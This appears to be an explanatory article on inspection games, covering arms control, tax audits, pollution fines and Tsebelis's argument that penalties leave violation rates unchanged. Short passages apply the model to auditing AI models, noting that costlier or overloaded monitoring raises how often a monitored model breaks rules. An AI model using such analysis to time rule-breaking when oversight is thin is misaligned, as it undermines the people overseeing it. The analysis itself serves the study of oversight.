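# Inspection games and how monitoring effort and violation rates settle together

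## What is an inspection game, and where did the idea come from?

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an overseer who wants a rule kept and an inspected party who may break it. The overseer must spend resources on every check. The inspected party gains from breaking the rule if nobody checks and loses if somebody does. Game theorists built the first of these models for arms control treaties, and later ones cover tax audits, pollution and fare-dodging. In all of them, the overseer's best inspection rate depends on how often the inspected party cheats, which in turn depends on the inspection rate, so the two rates must be calculated together.

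Tax is probably the easiest case to picture. A decorator does a job for cash and has to decide whether to report the money on her tax return. The tax office can audit her and find it, but audits take examiners' time, and there are far more returns than examiners. In fiscal year 2025, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) processed 271.4 million returns and other forms and, according to its *Compliance presence*, closed 497,621 examinations. The two counts don't cover exactly the same filings, but the ratio is roughly one examination for every 545 forms.

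Neither auditing everybody nor auditing nobody would last, because the office and taxpayers react to each other. If the office audited everybody, anyone who knew about the policy would report in full, since the penalty for hiding income is larger than the tax saved. The audits would then find nothing, and the office would want to pay for fewer of them. If it audited nobody, many people would hide cash because they would face no penalty, and an audit would then be well worth its cost.

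In 1997, the city treasurer of Munich complained to a newspaper that ticket inspectors on the city's public transport brought in only about half of what they cost, as Avenhaus (2004) recounts in *Applications of Inspection Games*. But it isn't obvious that a transport authority should want its inspectors to make a profit. A single inspector for the whole network would collect many fines, because so many passengers would ride without a ticket. With enough inspectors to check everyone, all the passengers would pay, and the inspectors would collect no fines.

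### The four outcomes

Each side has two options, which makes four outcomes, and four quantities describe them. The inspected party gains g from a violation and suffers a penalty p if the overseer catches it. An inspection costs the overseer k, whether or not it finds anything. An uncaught violation does harm r to the overseer, which an inspection would have prevented. For now, we assume that an inspection always catches a violation and never flags an innocent party.

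| | Inspected party complies | Inspected party violates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overseer inspects | Overseer: −k; inspected party: 0 | Overseer: −k; inspected party: g − p |
| Overseer does not inspect | Overseer: 0; inspected party: 0 | Overseer: −r; inspected party: g |

The penalty has to be larger than the gain (p > g), or getting caught would be no deterrent. The harm has to be larger than the cost of a check (r > k), or checking would never be worth it.

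Suppose a factory saves g = 1 by dumping its waste into a river. The dumping does r = 100 worth of damage, the fine for it is p = 10, and an inspection costs the overseer k = 5. If the overseer doesn't inspect and the factory complies, both sides are at 0. The factory can then gain 1 by dumping. This loses the overseer 100, so it would much rather spend 5 on an inspection. Under inspection, dumping leaves the factory at −9 (the gain of 1 minus the fine of 10), so it goes back to complying. The overseer is now spending 5 to inspect a factory that complies and would rather stop, which returns both sides to the starting point.

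A player's best response is whichever option gives that player the most, given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. None of the four cells in the table is a Nash equilibrium, because in each one at least one player would gain by switching. Von Stengel (2016) gives the general reason in *Recursive Inspection Games*. The inspector prefers to inspect only if the other party is violating, while that party prefers to violate only if it won't be inspected.

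Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, compare the inspection game to a penalty kick. The goalkeeper wants to dive to the side where the ball is going, and the kicker wants to send it to the other side. A kicker who always shoots left is easy to stop, so it makes sense to be unpredictable. The same is true for a tennis player choosing where to serve.

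A player who picks each option with some probability is using what game theorists call a mixed strategy. For the overseer, that probability is the monitoring rate, m, the chance that it inspects a given case. For the inspected party, it is the violation rate, v, the chance that it breaks the rule in a given case. Once mixed strategies are allowed, the game in the table does have a Nash equilibrium, a pair of rates at which neither side can gain by changing its own. For the factory, these are a violation rate of 5% and a monitoring rate of 10%. A violation rate can also describe a group in which nobody chooses at random. If one taxpayer in twenty always hides income and the other nineteen never do, the tax office faces a violation rate of 5%.

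The table simplifies the overseer's payoffs by assuming that the overseer loses nothing from a violation it catches, apart from the cost of the inspection, as if the inspector always arrived before the waste reached the water. This assumption suits a factory better than a treaty. In the arms control model that Avenhaus describes, the inspecting authority loses something even when it catches a state cheating, because it wanted the state to keep its word, and it loses more when the cheating goes undetected. Only the difference between those two losses matters for working out what each side will do, so r can stand for that difference.

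Rauhut and Junker use the same four letters but define the inspector's payoffs differently. Their inspector earns a reward r for catching a crime and loses nothing by missing one. When there is a violation to find, inspecting beats not inspecting by r − k in both versions, so the players have the same incentives and the equilibrium is the same. But an inspector rewarded for each catch is better off when there is more crime, which is a strange assumption about an overseer who cares about the harm.

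The cycle depends on inspections having a cost, k. If they were free, the last step would not happen, because the overseer would have no reason to stop visiting a compliant factory, and constant inspection with constant compliance would be stable. Avenhaus's simplest arms control model leaves out both inspection costs and false alarms. In that model, the state complies in equilibrium if an inspection is likely enough to detect a violation.

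### From test bans to ticket inspectors

Serious work on these games began in the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and an underground test looks a lot like a small earthquake on a seismograph. An inspector might be able to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors, but not all of them.

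Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, turned this into a game at RAND, the American research institution. The inspector can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events under a test ban or items coming off an assembly line under a limit on military production. Each inspection costs nothing but leaves one fewer for later, so the inspector has to decide how to spread them out.

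Dresher's game was zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side wins, the other loses. Treaties don't fit this model well, because both parties may prefer compliance to a detected violation. The factory example isn't zero-sum either, since the two payoffs add up to 0 when the factory complies unwatched and to −14 when the inspector catches it dumping. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped the zero-sum assumption. In his game, one player has promised to perform a duty and another may occasionally check. The inspector can announce a mixed strategy in advance, but the other player, having made a promise, can't openly threaten to break it. Maschler (1967), in *The inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, followed up by examining how the game depends on the system of detectors.

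After that, arms control treaties shaped much of the research. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the field's history into three phases. Until about 1968, research focused on the test ban and used mostly game theory, with less attention to measurement errors. The second phase focused on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which inspectors compare a state's records of nuclear material with what is physically there. These measurements are inexact, so a small discrepancy could be theft or measurement error, and the models had to include statistical decision theory. From 1985, new problems came from broader agreements, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, and from what many people saw as failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea.

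Meanwhile, people who used inspectors in other areas had noticed that they faced the same problem. By the time *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveyed the field for a handbook of game theory, applications of inspection games included auditing and accounting, insurance, and environmental surveillance. Von Stengel later also listed fare evasion and homeland security.

An inspection game needs both an opponent who plans around the checks and a rule that the overseer is trying to get the opponent to keep. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, exclude quality control because a faulty batch of bolts can't plan to evade inspection. They also exclude a submarine hiding from a destroyer in wartime, because the submarine is evading detection but isn't breaking a rule by hiding.

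### Becker's model of crime

The tax version of the game began partly as an objection to an older and much better-known theory, the model of crime that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. In *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that work, Becker (1974) argues that people offend when they expect to do better by offending than by spending their time and resources on something else. The model doesn't require a special criminal psychology. In the notation used here, someone who neither seeks nor avoids risk offends when the gain g exceeds the penalty p multiplied by the chance of being caught. Fewer people therefore offend when the penalty or the chance of being caught rises.

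Becker mainly wanted to know what a society should do about this. He added up the damage from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders and the social cost of punishing them, and looked for the chance of conviction and the level of punishment that would make the total smallest. A well-known result is that if offenders are indifferent to risk, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves the number of offences unchanged and saves money on police and courts. Repeating the change saves more each time, so the cheapest policy is to catch hardly anyone and punish those few very severely.

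Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, thought that this tradition had left out one of the players, the tax office. Models of tax evasion in Becker's style treated the tax office's actions as "exogenous parameters", numbers supplied from outside the model. This is slightly unfair to Becker, whose society does choose the chance of conviction, and Graetz and colleagues acknowledge that he was asking what policy ought to be. But his society chooses that chance with the total loss in mind, and it then stays fixed while offenders respond to it. The model includes no official who decides whether each return is worth examining.

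Graetz and colleagues modeled tax enforcement as a game in which the taxpayer reports an income and the tax office, after seeing the report, decides whether to audit. The office tries to maximize revenue after audit costs. Some taxpayers are "habitual compliers", who report correctly whatever the odds of an audit, and the rest are the calculating taxpayers of the standard theory. The office can't commit to an audit policy beforehand. Once the returns are in, an office that had promised many audits would often prefer not to carry them out, and taxpayers who expected this would ignore the promise.

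How much this matters in practice depends on what changes the audit rate. A recent American example looks at first more like Becker's model. The IRS lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and it started about 30% fewer audits of individuals, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026). The cause was a government-wide effort to shrink the federal workforce, not greater honesty among taxpayers. In Becker's model, the lower chance of being caught leads to more evasion, and the analysis ends there. In an inspection game, the extra evasion also makes each remaining audit more worthwhile, which gives the tax office a reason to raise the audit rate again as far as its budget allows.

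The two approaches can disagree sharply about policy. In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), the political scientist George Tsebelis modelled crime as a game between criminals and police and, as the title suggests, reached a conclusion far from Becker's.

The same question arises when a person or another model checks some of the work of an AI model that developers train towards whatever earns reward. If checking takes more effort because the work gets longer or harder to follow, what happens to the amount of checking and to how often the model breaks the rules?

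## How do the monitoring rate and the violation rate settle together?

An inspection is worth its cost only if violations are common enough. In the factory example, an inspection costs the overseer 5, while skipping it costs 100 if the factory has dumped its waste, so at a violation rate of v the average cost of skipping is 100v. If the factory dumps 3% of the time, skipping costs 3 on average and the overseer shouldn't inspect at all. If it dumps 8% of the time, skipping costs 8 and the overseer should inspect every case. The two options cost the same when

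v × r = k, or v = k/r

which is 5/100, or 5%.

The factory can make a similar calculation. Complying earns it 0. Dumping earns g but brings a fine of p with probability m, so on average it is worth g − m × p. If the overseer inspects 4% of the time, that comes to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the factory should always dump. If the overseer inspects 15% of the time, dumping is worth −0.5 and the factory should never do it. Dumping and complying are equally good when

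m × p = g, or m = g/p

which is 1/10, or 10%. This rate is the deterrence threshold. At any higher monitoring rate, violating no longer pays.

No other pair of rates is an equilibrium. If the factory dumped more than 5% of the time, the overseer would inspect every case, and the factory would then stop dumping. If it dumped less than 5% of the time, the overseer would never inspect, and the factory would then dump every time. The same reasoning rules out any monitoring rate other than 10%.

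At a monitoring rate of 10%, the factory does equally well whether it dumps every day, never, or 5% of the time. It stays at 5% because if it dumped more often, the overseer would have a reason to inspect more, and the factory would then do better by not dumping.

Each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs. The violation rate has to leave the overseer indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so it depends on k and r. The monitoring rate has to leave the factory indifferent between dumping and complying, so it depends on g and p.

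Rasmusen (1992), in *Heterogeneous Players and Specialized Models*, gives an example from American football. The attacking team can pass or run with the ball, and the defending team has to guess which. Suppose the attacking captain dislikes passing to his receivers because he is jealous of the attention they get. In equilibrium, he passes just as often even as his jealousy grows. The defenders know that he is reluctant, so they guard against the pass less, and passing becomes easy enough to make up for his dislike of it.

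### Why a higher penalty doesn't reduce violations

Suppose the government doubles the fine for dumping, from 10 to 20. The monitoring rate falls to 1/20, or 5%. The violation rate, k/r, doesn't depend on the fine p, so it stays at 5%.

Immediately after the change, the overseer is still inspecting 10% of the time, and dumping is now worth 1 − 2 = −1, so the factory stops. The overseer then finds nothing and cuts back its inspections. Once the monitoring rate drops below 5%, dumping is profitable again. In the new equilibrium, the average fine for a violation (m × p) is still 1, because it has to match the gain. The overseer ends up trading a lower chance of conviction for a harsher punishment without planning to, whereas Becker's society would make that trade deliberately to save money.

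Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, accuses researchers who miss this of the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", which is treating a rational opponent as part of nature. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella faces a one-person problem, because the decision doesn't affect the chance of rain. But a driver deciding whether to speed when the police may be patrolling has to consider that the police respond to how people drive. Tsebelis finds the same mistake in work on regulation, international economic sanctions and organisations.

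The argument applies to rewards too. If a subsidy for waste treatment halved the factory's gain from dumping, the monitoring rate would again fall to 5% and the violation rate wouldn't change. Tsebelis concluded in his 1990 article that a government has to change the payoffs of the police to reduce crime. In the factory example, if the overseer valued each catch at 200 instead of 100, the violation rate would fall to 2.5%, but the monitoring rate would stay at 10%. Cheaper inspections would also lower the violation rate, as the next section explains.

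### What the equilibrium costs the overseer

An overseer that is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting loses the same amount on average either way. It loses k whenever it inspects, so its average loss per case in equilibrium is also k, the same as if it inspected every case.

| | Fine of 10 | Fine of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring rate | 10% | 5% |
| Violation rate | 5% | 5% |
| Average spending on inspections | 0.50 | 0.25 |
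| Average harm from uncaught violations | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Overseer's average loss per case | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Doubling the fine saves the overseer 0.25 per case on inspections, but the overseer then misses more of the dumping, which adds 0.25 per case in damage to the river. These cancel out, so the larger fine doesn't help the overseer.

Game theorists call an equilibrium unprofitable if it gives the players no more than they could have guaranteed themselves. *The unprofitability of mixed-strategy equilibria in two-person games* (Holler, 1990) discusses this property. The overseer could guarantee a loss of at most 5 by inspecting every case, and the factory could guarantee a payoff of 0 by always complying. In equilibrium they average the same payoffs but take more risk. The two safe options don't form an equilibrium, though, because the overseer would want to stop inspecting a factory that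 always complied. The overseer would do much better if it could commit to a monitoring rate slightly above 10%, as a later section explains.

The overseer's loss equals k only if catching a violation prevents all of the harm. Suppose dumping caused damage of 20 even when an inspector caught it, and 120 otherwise. The difference would still be 100, so neither rate would change, but the overseer would lose an average of 6 per case instead of 5.

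### The debate over Tsebelis's result

Political scientists and economists argued about this for years, largely over whether the two-by-two table accurately represents law enforcement. Most of the critics changed one of its assumptions.

The table assumes that the two sides meet only once. In *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), William Bianco argued for a repeated game, while Tsebelis defended his original analysis. An overseer who deals with the same factory every month can respond to dumping with extra visits the next month, or keep checking after finding nothing so that the factory takes the overseer seriously. Repeated games often have many equilibria, so there may be no single violation rate to predict. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi 2010) models one long-lived inspector who faces a population of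 would-be criminals with short horizons and limited rationality.

In the same exchange, Peter Ordeshook objected to having only two players and accused Tsebelis of technical errors. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment: Further Reflections on the Counterintuitive Results of Mixed Equilibria Games*, found that Tsebelis's result holds in some games and fails in others, depending on how a player is linked to others in a similar position. The journal that published Tsebelis's 1990 article also published separate replies to it, including Mayer's *Comment on Tsebelis's "Penalty has no Impact on Crime"* (1991).

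*Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game* (Spengler, 2012) models bribery as a game between a briber, an official who may or may not return the favour, and an inspector. With three players, many combinations of bribes and returned favours make an inspection just worth its cost, so the inspector's indifference no longer determines a single violation rate. Which combination occurs depends on the penalties.

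Suppose an inspection costs 5, a bribe does 20 worth of harm if the official doesn't return the favour, and it does 100 if the official does. If officials return the favour for half of all bribes, the inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when people offer bribes in 8.3% of cases, and completed corruption occurs in 4.2%. A harsher penalty for returning the favour could cut that share from half to a quarter. People would then offer bribes more often, in 12.5% of cases, but completed corruption would fall to 3.1%. In Spengler's model, penalties on the briber can make bribes rarer, but officials return the favour so much more often that completed corruption rises.

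Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, named Tsebelis's result the "Payoff Irrelevance Proposition" and argued that it holds only in special circumstances. It fails if the overseer moves first, announcing a monitoring rate and keeping to it. An announced rate of 8% would deter the factory at a fine of 20 but not at a fine of 10.

The result can also fail if one side chooses how much to violate and the other how much to inspect. A factory that can dump any amount keeps dumping until the saving from the last barrel equals the expected fine for it, so a higher fine makes it dump less. The overseer then has less to find and inspects less, but not so much less that dumping returns to its old level, at least if each extra unit of inspection costs more than the last. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also found that even with all-or-nothing choices, the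 result holds only for small changes in payoffs.

Tsebelis (1993) answered in *Penalty and Crime* with two new models, one in which each side is uncertain about the other and one in which the players have more than two options. In both, penalties still affected police behavior but not the amount of crime. According to Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, Tsebelis attributed Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's different conclusion to their use of non-linear payoffs.

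Franckx tried to settle this part of the dispute with a model in which a firm chooses among several levels of spending on compliance, each with its own fine. The agency can't commit to an inspection rate and gets none of the fine money. He found that small changes in the fines don't affect the firm's behaviour, while large ones can change which violations it considers.

Suppose the factory has a third option, a cheap filter that removes some of the waste. Using it saves the factory 0.5 compared with full treatment, causes 20 in harm and carries a fine of 6. When the fine for dumping everything is 10, the overseer inspects 10% of the time, so the filter's expected value to the factory is 0.5 − 0.1 × 6 = −0.1. The factory never uses it and still dumps everything 5% of the time, as before. Raising the larger fine to 11 lowers the monitoring rate to about 9% but doesn't change what the factory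 does.

But if the fine for dumping everything rises to 20, a monitoring rate of 5% is no longer enough, because using the filter would still gain the factory 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. At the new equilibrium, the overseer inspects 8.3% of the time. The factory never dumps everything, but it uses the filter 25% of the time, the rate at which a harm of 20 justifies an inspection costing 5. The larger fine has eliminated the worst violation but made violations overall five times as common. The average harm, before counting what inspections prevent, is still 5 per case.

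A simpler way to make the penalty affect the violation rate is to let the overseer keep the fine. In *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, Chiarini and Marzano (2016) use a game in which a tax office collects both the unpaid tax and the fine from anyone it catches. The office receives everything the evader pays, so r equals p and the violation rate becomes k/p. If g is 1, p is 10 and an audit costs 0.5, taxpayers evade 5% of the time and the office audits 10% of the time. Doubling p halves both rates, to 2.5% and 5%.

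Chiarini and Marzano go further and call Tsebelis's conclusion misleading, arguing that the two sides' payoffs in a crime game can't be independent. That seems too strong. Police officers don't normally receive the fines they impose, and a longer prison sentence may give them no extra reason to patrol. A harsher penalty can even raise the violation rate if it means a longer and more expensive trial, because the overseer then gains less from each catch. The outcome depends on how p affects r, which probably varies from one kind of offence to another.

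Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, broke the payoffs into parts and used empirical studies to rebuild them. He found that harsher punishment may reduce offending, although its effect was less certain than that of crime prevention programmes. But this result holds only if the authorities keep enforcement constant, and in Tsebelis's argument a change in enforcement cancels the penalty's effect.

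Gordon Tullock, an economist, doubted that the police are free to make this change. In *Further Comments on Penalty and Crime* (1995), he objected that Tsebelis's theory requires police who can undermine the legislature's decisions for their own ends, when in fact they work under supervision. Tsebelis replied in the same issue with *Another Response to Gordon Tullock* (1995). Supervision would matter if it kept the monitoring rate unchanged after violations fell, but less so if the supervisors also wanted to save money on inspections that found nothing.

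### What does a 5% chance of violating mean?

A tax office might choose which returns to audit at random, for example by having a computer draw a tenth of them, so that taxpayers can't work out which ones it will pick. A factory manager seems less likely to decide at random each morning whether to pollute a river.

The equilibrium doesn't require that. As Rasmusen says, a player's actions only have to look random to the other side. A football captain could pass whenever the number of minutes left is even, and defenders who didn't spot the pattern would still face a mixed strategy. Likewise, the 5% can be the probability the overseer assigns to a violation, even if the factory doesn't decide at random.

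The game theorist John Harsanyi developed this idea in 1973. He supposed that each player has small, private reasons for preferring one option. Suppose the gain from dumping varies evenly between 0.95 and 1.05 from one factory to the next, and the cost of an inspection varies evenly between 4.9 and 5.1 from one day to the next. Each side knows its own number but only the range of the other's. A factory then dumps if its gain is above about 1.045, and the overseer inspects if the day's cost is below about 4.92. Nobody randomises and almost nobody is indifferent, but overall, factories dump 4.9% of the time and the overseer inspects 10.5% of the time. As the private differences shrink, these rates approach 5% and 10%.

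The violation rate can also be a share of a population, but only if enough of its members are willing to cheat. If 80% of factories were habitual compliers, like some of the taxpayers in the model by Graetz and colleagues, an overall violation rate of 5% would mean that the remaining factories dumped 25% of the time. If 97% were habitual compliers, the violation rate would be only 3% even if the rest dumped constantly, which is too low to justify an inspection. The overseer would never inspect, the other 3% would always dump, and raising the fine would change neither rate.

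## What happens to both rates when monitoring becomes more expensive?

The two rates respond quite differently depending on how monitoring becomes more expensive. Every inspection might cost more, perhaps because inspectors' wages have gone up. Each additional inspection might cost more than the last, because the overseer visits the nearest factories first. Or the cost per inspection might stay the same while new factories keep opening and the overseer's budget doesn't grow.

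### When every inspection costs more

If the cost of an inspection, k, rises from 5 to 20, the monitoring rate, g/p, stays at 10% because the factory's payoffs haven't changed. But the violation rate, k/r, quadruples to 20%.

When the price of an inspection goes up, the overseer cuts back only at first. The factory is still dumping 5% of the time, so an inspection that costs 20 prevents an average of only 5 in harm. The overseer stops inspecting, and the factory starts dumping more. Once it dumps more than 20% of the time, inspections are worth paying for again.

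| Cost of an inspection | 2.5 | 5 | 20 | 80 | 120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Violation rate | 2.5% | 5% | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Undetected violations, as a share of all cases | 2.25% | 4.5% | 18% | 72% | 100% |
| Average spending on inspections | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Overseer's average loss per case | 2.5 | 5 | 20 | 80 | 100 |

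Once k exceeds r, an inspection costs more than the harm it could prevent, even if the overseer were certain of finding a violation. The overseer then stops monitoring, and the factory always dumps. The monitoring rate stays at 10% until k passes r and then drops to zero, so an observer watching only that rate could not tell that the threshold was near.

When more expensive inspections raise dumping from 5% to 20%, the overseer still inspects as often as before, so an observer could easily conclude that the factories have become greedier or less afraid of the fine. A government that believed this might double the fine, which would lower the monitoring rate without reducing dumping. Inspectors would also find dumping on 20% of their visits instead of 5%, which might look like better detective work.

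The same formula applies in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), where one AI model solves tasks and an auditor can pay to check its work. In equilibrium, the probability that the solver behaves as intended depends only on the auditor's payoffs, so a more expensive audit makes good behaviour rarer, even if the auditor checks just as often.

Monitoring can also stop long before k reaches r if too few factories would ever dump, as in the earlier example with 97% habitual compliers. If only a fifth of them have waste to dump on a given day and the overseer can't tell which, it stops monitoring once the price passes 20. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) derives a condition of this kind for agents who can only sometimes commit an infraction. If monitoring wouldn't be worthwhile even when they took every chance, the only equilibrium has no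 monitoring, and agents violate whenever they can.

If the inspected parties have to help pay for monitoring, a high enough cost can prevent the agreement altogether, leaving no rule to violate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments deciding whether to pause their AI programs, each of which must pay its share of the verification costs before the agreement starts. Each prefers a joint pause to a race, but without monitoring each would do better to advance whatever the other did. A country will pay no more for verification than it gains from cooperation, so it refuses the agreement if adequate monitoring costs more than that.

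### The tax version

Graetz and colleagues worked out how more expensive audits would affect tax evasion. In their game, a taxpayer's income is either high or low. Nobody overstates their income, so auditing a high report would waste money. A low report may come from someone with a low income or from a high earner who is lying.

Suppose a high earner who reports a low income saves g = 1 in tax and pays p = 10 if an audit finds the false report. The tax office keeps this money, so r is also 10. If an audit costs k = 1, it pays for itself when at least 10% of low reports are false. The k/r rule still holds, but it applies only to low reports.

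In a hypothetical population of 1,000 taxpayers, 360 have low incomes and 640 have high incomes. Of the high earners, 400 comply out of habit and 240 are strategic and lie when it pays. In equilibrium, 40 of the strategic taxpayers report low incomes. The tax office therefore receives 400 low-income reports, of which 10% are false. It audits 10% of the 400, or 40 reports.

If the cost of an audit doubles to 2, then 20% of low reports must be false before auditing pays. The number of liars rises to 90, which makes 450 low reports. The chance of an audit for each low report is still 10%, because the strategic taxpayers' payoffs haven't changed. The office therefore carries out 45 audits, more than when audits were cheaper.

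Economists call this an interior solution because both rates lie between 0% and 100%. There is also a corner solution, in which the strategic taxpayers always lie and the office never audits. With these numbers, it occurs once an audit costs more than 4. Even if all 240 strategic taxpayers lied, they would file only 40% of the 600 low reports, so an audit would bring in 4 on average. The office would stop auditing even though catching a liar is worth 10, because it can't tell the liars from the 360 people who really have low incomes.

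At the corner, where the office audits no reports, small changes in the cost of an audit make no difference. If the cost fell from 5 to 4.5, there would still be no audits and 240 liars. At a cost of 3, the office would again audit 10% of low reports, and the number of liars would drop to about 154.

Roscoe Egger, then head of the IRS, worried that habitual compliers were becoming rarer. In the interior solution, their decline has no effect on total evasion. If 300 of the high earners were strategic instead of 240, each would be less likely to lie, and there would still be 40 liars at an audit cost of 1, because any more would bring more audits. Graetz and colleagues called this conclusion provocative and warned against basing policy on such a simple model.

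Complicated tax laws can make audits more expensive for both sides. Suppose they double the office's cost per audit from 1 to 2, and an audit now also costs the taxpayer 2.5 in time and accountants' fees. An audit then costs a liar 12.5 instead of 10, so the office needs to audit only 8% of low reports to leave the strategic taxpayers indifferent. There are again 90 liars and 450 low reports, but only 36 audits. In the model, evasion rises because of the office's higher costs, and the audit rate falls because of the taxpayers' higher costs. An observer who saw fewer audits and more evasion would probably mistake the drop in audits for the cause of the evasion.

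If audits and evasion both rise when audits become more expensive, someone who measures deterrence by simply comparing the two in tax records could wrongly conclude that audits encourage evasion. A 1985 study by Witte and Woodbury found that in some groups of taxpayers, a higher chance of a civil fraud penalty went with lower compliance. Graetz and colleagues suggest that this may have happened because evasion also affects enforcement, though they add that audit rates may be a poor measure of the chance of detection.

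### When each additional inspection costs more than the last

An overseer with ten factories in town and ten in the mountains would start with the ones in town. To allow for this, let C(m) be the total cost per case of monitoring at rate m. Its derivative, C′(m), is the cost of monitoring slightly more, measured per inspection. Monitoring slightly more also prevents an average of v × r in harm per inspection, so the overseer keeps adding inspections until the two are equal:

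C′(m) = v × r

The factory's payoffs still require m to equal g/p, which gives

v = C′(g/p) / r

If every inspection costs the same, C′ is just k and the formula reduces to k/r. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) derives a version of this for an inspector facing a large population. In that paper's model, the inspector also collects the fines, whereas here r stays at 100 whatever the fine is.

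Suppose C(m) = 25m², so that C′(m) = 50m. With a fine of 10, the monitoring rate is 10%, the last inspection costs 5 and the violation rate is 5%, as before. If the fine doubles to 20, the monitoring rate falls to 5%, the last inspection costs 2.5 and the violation rate falls to 2.5%.

Tsebelis's paradox is weaker when each inspection costs more than the last. If every inspection costs 5, the overseer needs a violation rate of 5% to justify any of them, however few it carries out. With rising costs, a higher fine lets the overseer drop the most expensive inspections, and a lower violation rate is enough to justify the rest. The fine still affects the violation rate only indirectly, through the cost of inspecting.

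The overseer now benefits from the higher fine as well. Its average loss per case falls from 4.75 to about 2.44, whereas it stayed at 5 with a constant price.

The size of the effect depends on how steeply costs rise. If C(m) = 4m + 5m², the last inspection still costs 5 at a monitoring rate of 10%, but 4.5 at a rate of 5%. Doubling the fine, which halves the monitoring rate from 10% to 5%, would reduce violations only from 5% to 4.5%. An inspectorate whose visits all cost about the same should expect something close to Tsebelis's result, while one with a few easy cases and many hard ones should expect a larger effect.

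The effect also depends on which inspections become more expensive. If all costs double, the violation rate doubles and the monitoring rate stays the same, as in the simpler model. If only the inspections beyond the first 10% of cases become more expensive, neither rate changes, because the overseer wasn't carrying those out.

When each additional inspection costs more than the last, monitoring doesn't have to stop all at once. Suppose C(m) = 600m², so that C′(m) = 1,200m. At a rate of 10%, the last inspection would cost 120, which is more than the harm of 100 it could prevent. The overseer therefore stops at 8.3%, where the last inspection costs 100. This rate is below the deterrence threshold, so the factories always dump and every inspection finds a violation.

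### When cases multiply but the budget doesn't

Now suppose the overseer has enough staff for at most 100 inspections a day. With 500 factories, it can inspect the 10% that the usual equilibrium requires, which is 50 a day, and the violation rate is 5%. With 1,000 factories, it needs all 100 inspections, and the violation rate is still 5%, or 50 violations a day. With 1,001 factories, it can inspect at most 9.99% of them. Dumping is then worth 1 − 0.999 = 0.001 to each factory, so they all do it, and violations rise to 1,001 a day.

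The jump is sudden because, below 1,000 factories, the overseer can respond to any increase in dumping with more inspections, and the prospect of those inspections keeps dumping down. At full capacity, the overseer can't add inspections, so the fine can't become any more likely. Each factory weighs the gain from dumping against that fine, and since the factories are identical, they all reach the same conclusion.

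A higher price can cause the same collapse if the budget is a sum of money. An overseer with 500 to spend each day can afford 100 inspections at a price of 5. At a price of 20, the overseer can afford only 25, which is enough to deter 250 factories. With 800 factories, the price rise would push the violation rate from 5% to 100%, whereas it would reach 20% if the overseer had no spending limit.

Catches per inspector would again be misleading, because they would rise as deterrence collapsed. In the factory example, the inspectors catch 5 violations a day when there are 1,000 factories and 100 a day when there are 1,001.

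Partly closing the shortfall in inspections achieves little. If there were 2,000 factories and the overseer hired enough staff for 150 inspections, the monitoring rate would rise from 5% to 7.5%. The additional inspections would prevent some harm directly, but every factory would go on dumping until capacity reached 200. Raising the fine would now be very effective, because a fine slightly above 20 lowers the deterrence threshold below 5%, which makes 100 inspections enough to deter all 2,000 factories.

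The collapse is less abrupt if the factories differ. If the gain from dumping varies evenly between 0.95 and 1.05, the violation rate rises from 5% to 100% as the number of factories grows from about 957 to 1,053. If the gain varies between 0.5 and 1.5, the same rise occurs between about 690 and 2,000 factories. Graetz and colleagues likewise concluded that the total collapse in their model came largely from allowing only two income levels, which makes evasion all or nothing. When taxpayers can choose how much to hide, a tight budget leads them to hide more, but the change is less drastic.

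### When violators crowd each other out

So far, the overseer has picked factories at random, so one factory's dumping doesn't affect another's chance of inspection. A tax office instead picks from the suspicious returns. Each additional liar adds to that pile and, if the number of audits is fixed, lowers the chance that any other return in it is audited. *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1984) calls this a "congestion" effect.

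Suppose the office auditing the 1,000 taxpayers from before can manage at most 50 audits, each costing 1. It needs only 40 to sustain the earlier equilibrium, in which 40 people lie. But if all 240 strategic taxpayers lie, there are 600 low reports, and 50 audits cover only 8.3% of them. Lying is then worthwhile for each of the 240 as long as the others also lie. With the same budget, the office could end up with 40 liars or 240, depending on what taxpayers expect each other to do.

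In *Tax Riots*, Bassetto and Phelan (2006) found a similar problem in a tax system designed to maximize households' welfare. When many households claim low incomes, each is less likely to be audited. The system also redistributes more because times appear hard, which makes a false claim more rewarding. With enough households, there is always a second equilibrium in which they all claim to be poor.

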